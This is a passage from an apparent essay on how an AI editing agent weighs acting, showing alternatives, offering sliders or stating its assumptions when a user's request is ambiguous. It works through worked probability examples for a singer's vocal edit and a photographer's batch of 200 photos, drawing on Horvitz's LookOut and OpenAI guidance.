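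The user's own history may be the most promising source of these probabilities. LookOut started with a classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, then kept learning from the user's behavior. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut saved that message as an example of one that called for scheduling. Horvitz describes this as a working feature but doesn't report how well calibrated the probabilities were. A creative agent could learn in the same way from the edits that the user keeps or undoes.

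Suppose the agent starts at p = 0.6 and gives this estimate as much weight as five past requests, three for body and two for less harshness. After the singer has kept n edits that added body and undone none:

p = (3 + n) / (5 + n)

After four such edits, p is 0.78 and the agent can stop showing alternatives for a single vocal. For an edit with the stakes of the 200 photos, it would need 18 such edits. The calculation counts every kept edit as a correct choice, but people also keep edits because they are busy, and they accept results more readily after answering questions. An agent that learns only from acceptance will therefore tend to become overconfident. It could correct for this by occasionally showing both versions even when it is fairly sure, and checking whether the singer picks the one it expected.

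### Mixed policies

An agent can combine the options by making one edit and adding a slider, as some current products do. Suppose that having to move the slider takes 1 point off the result. If the slider runs from more body to less harshness, the singer can always reach the right version, and at p = 0.6 the result is worth 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 9.6, well above the 8.1 for showing two versions.

If the slider only controls the amount of body, it does nothing for a singer who wants less harshness, and the value drops back to 6.8. The slider is better than showing alternatives if it can reach the other reading at least 46 percent of the time. Sliders are therefore a good choice when the agent is unsure how much change the user wants, but a poor one when it is unsure what kind.

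Stating an assumption is even less of a burden. The agent could write, "I added body in the low notes. If you meant less harshness, I can do that instead." The singer can still undo the edit, and also knows what to listen for and what to ask for next. If this raised the share of wrong edits that singers catch from 50 to 80 percent, the average loss from a mistake would fall from 5 points to 3.2. Acting would then be worth 8.7 and showing 8.3, so this short message could be enough to make acting the better choice. No study discussed here has measured how stating assumptions affects creative edits.

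The agent can state its assumption without interrupting the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer wants only code, so the assistant puts its assumption in a code comment. An audio agent could name the new effect "Warm: more body", so anyone who opens the project later can see how the agent interpreted the request.

Horvitz also recommends that an unsure assistant do less, but do it correctly. If LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week. For the photos, the agent could make a slight change that suits both readings. If that were worth 7 points to either kind of user, it would beat both acting (6.0) and showing (6.5). Such a change is hard to find, because a compromise between two tastes may satisfy neither kind of user.

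For large edits, the agent can also decide after each comparison whether to show another. At p = 0.9, it could start by showing the photographer two versions of one photo. If the photographer picks the version the agent expected, which happens 86 percent of the time, the agent can be more than 99 percent sure of its reading and edit all 200 photos. If the photographer picks the other version, the agent is only 68 percent sure of the new reading, so it should show another pair, using a different photo. This policy is worth 7.8 points, compared with 6.5 for showing one pair and following the choice, because most photographers only have to make one comparison.

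The second comparison helps only if it gives the photographer a fresh chance to judge the edit. If the first photo was a sunset, both versions may have looked warm for reasons unrelated to the edit, so the second should be a different kind of photo, such as an indoor portrait. The agent shouldn't show comparisons for the whole set because, as OpenAI warns, people who have to confirm trivial steps may get into the habit of approving everything.
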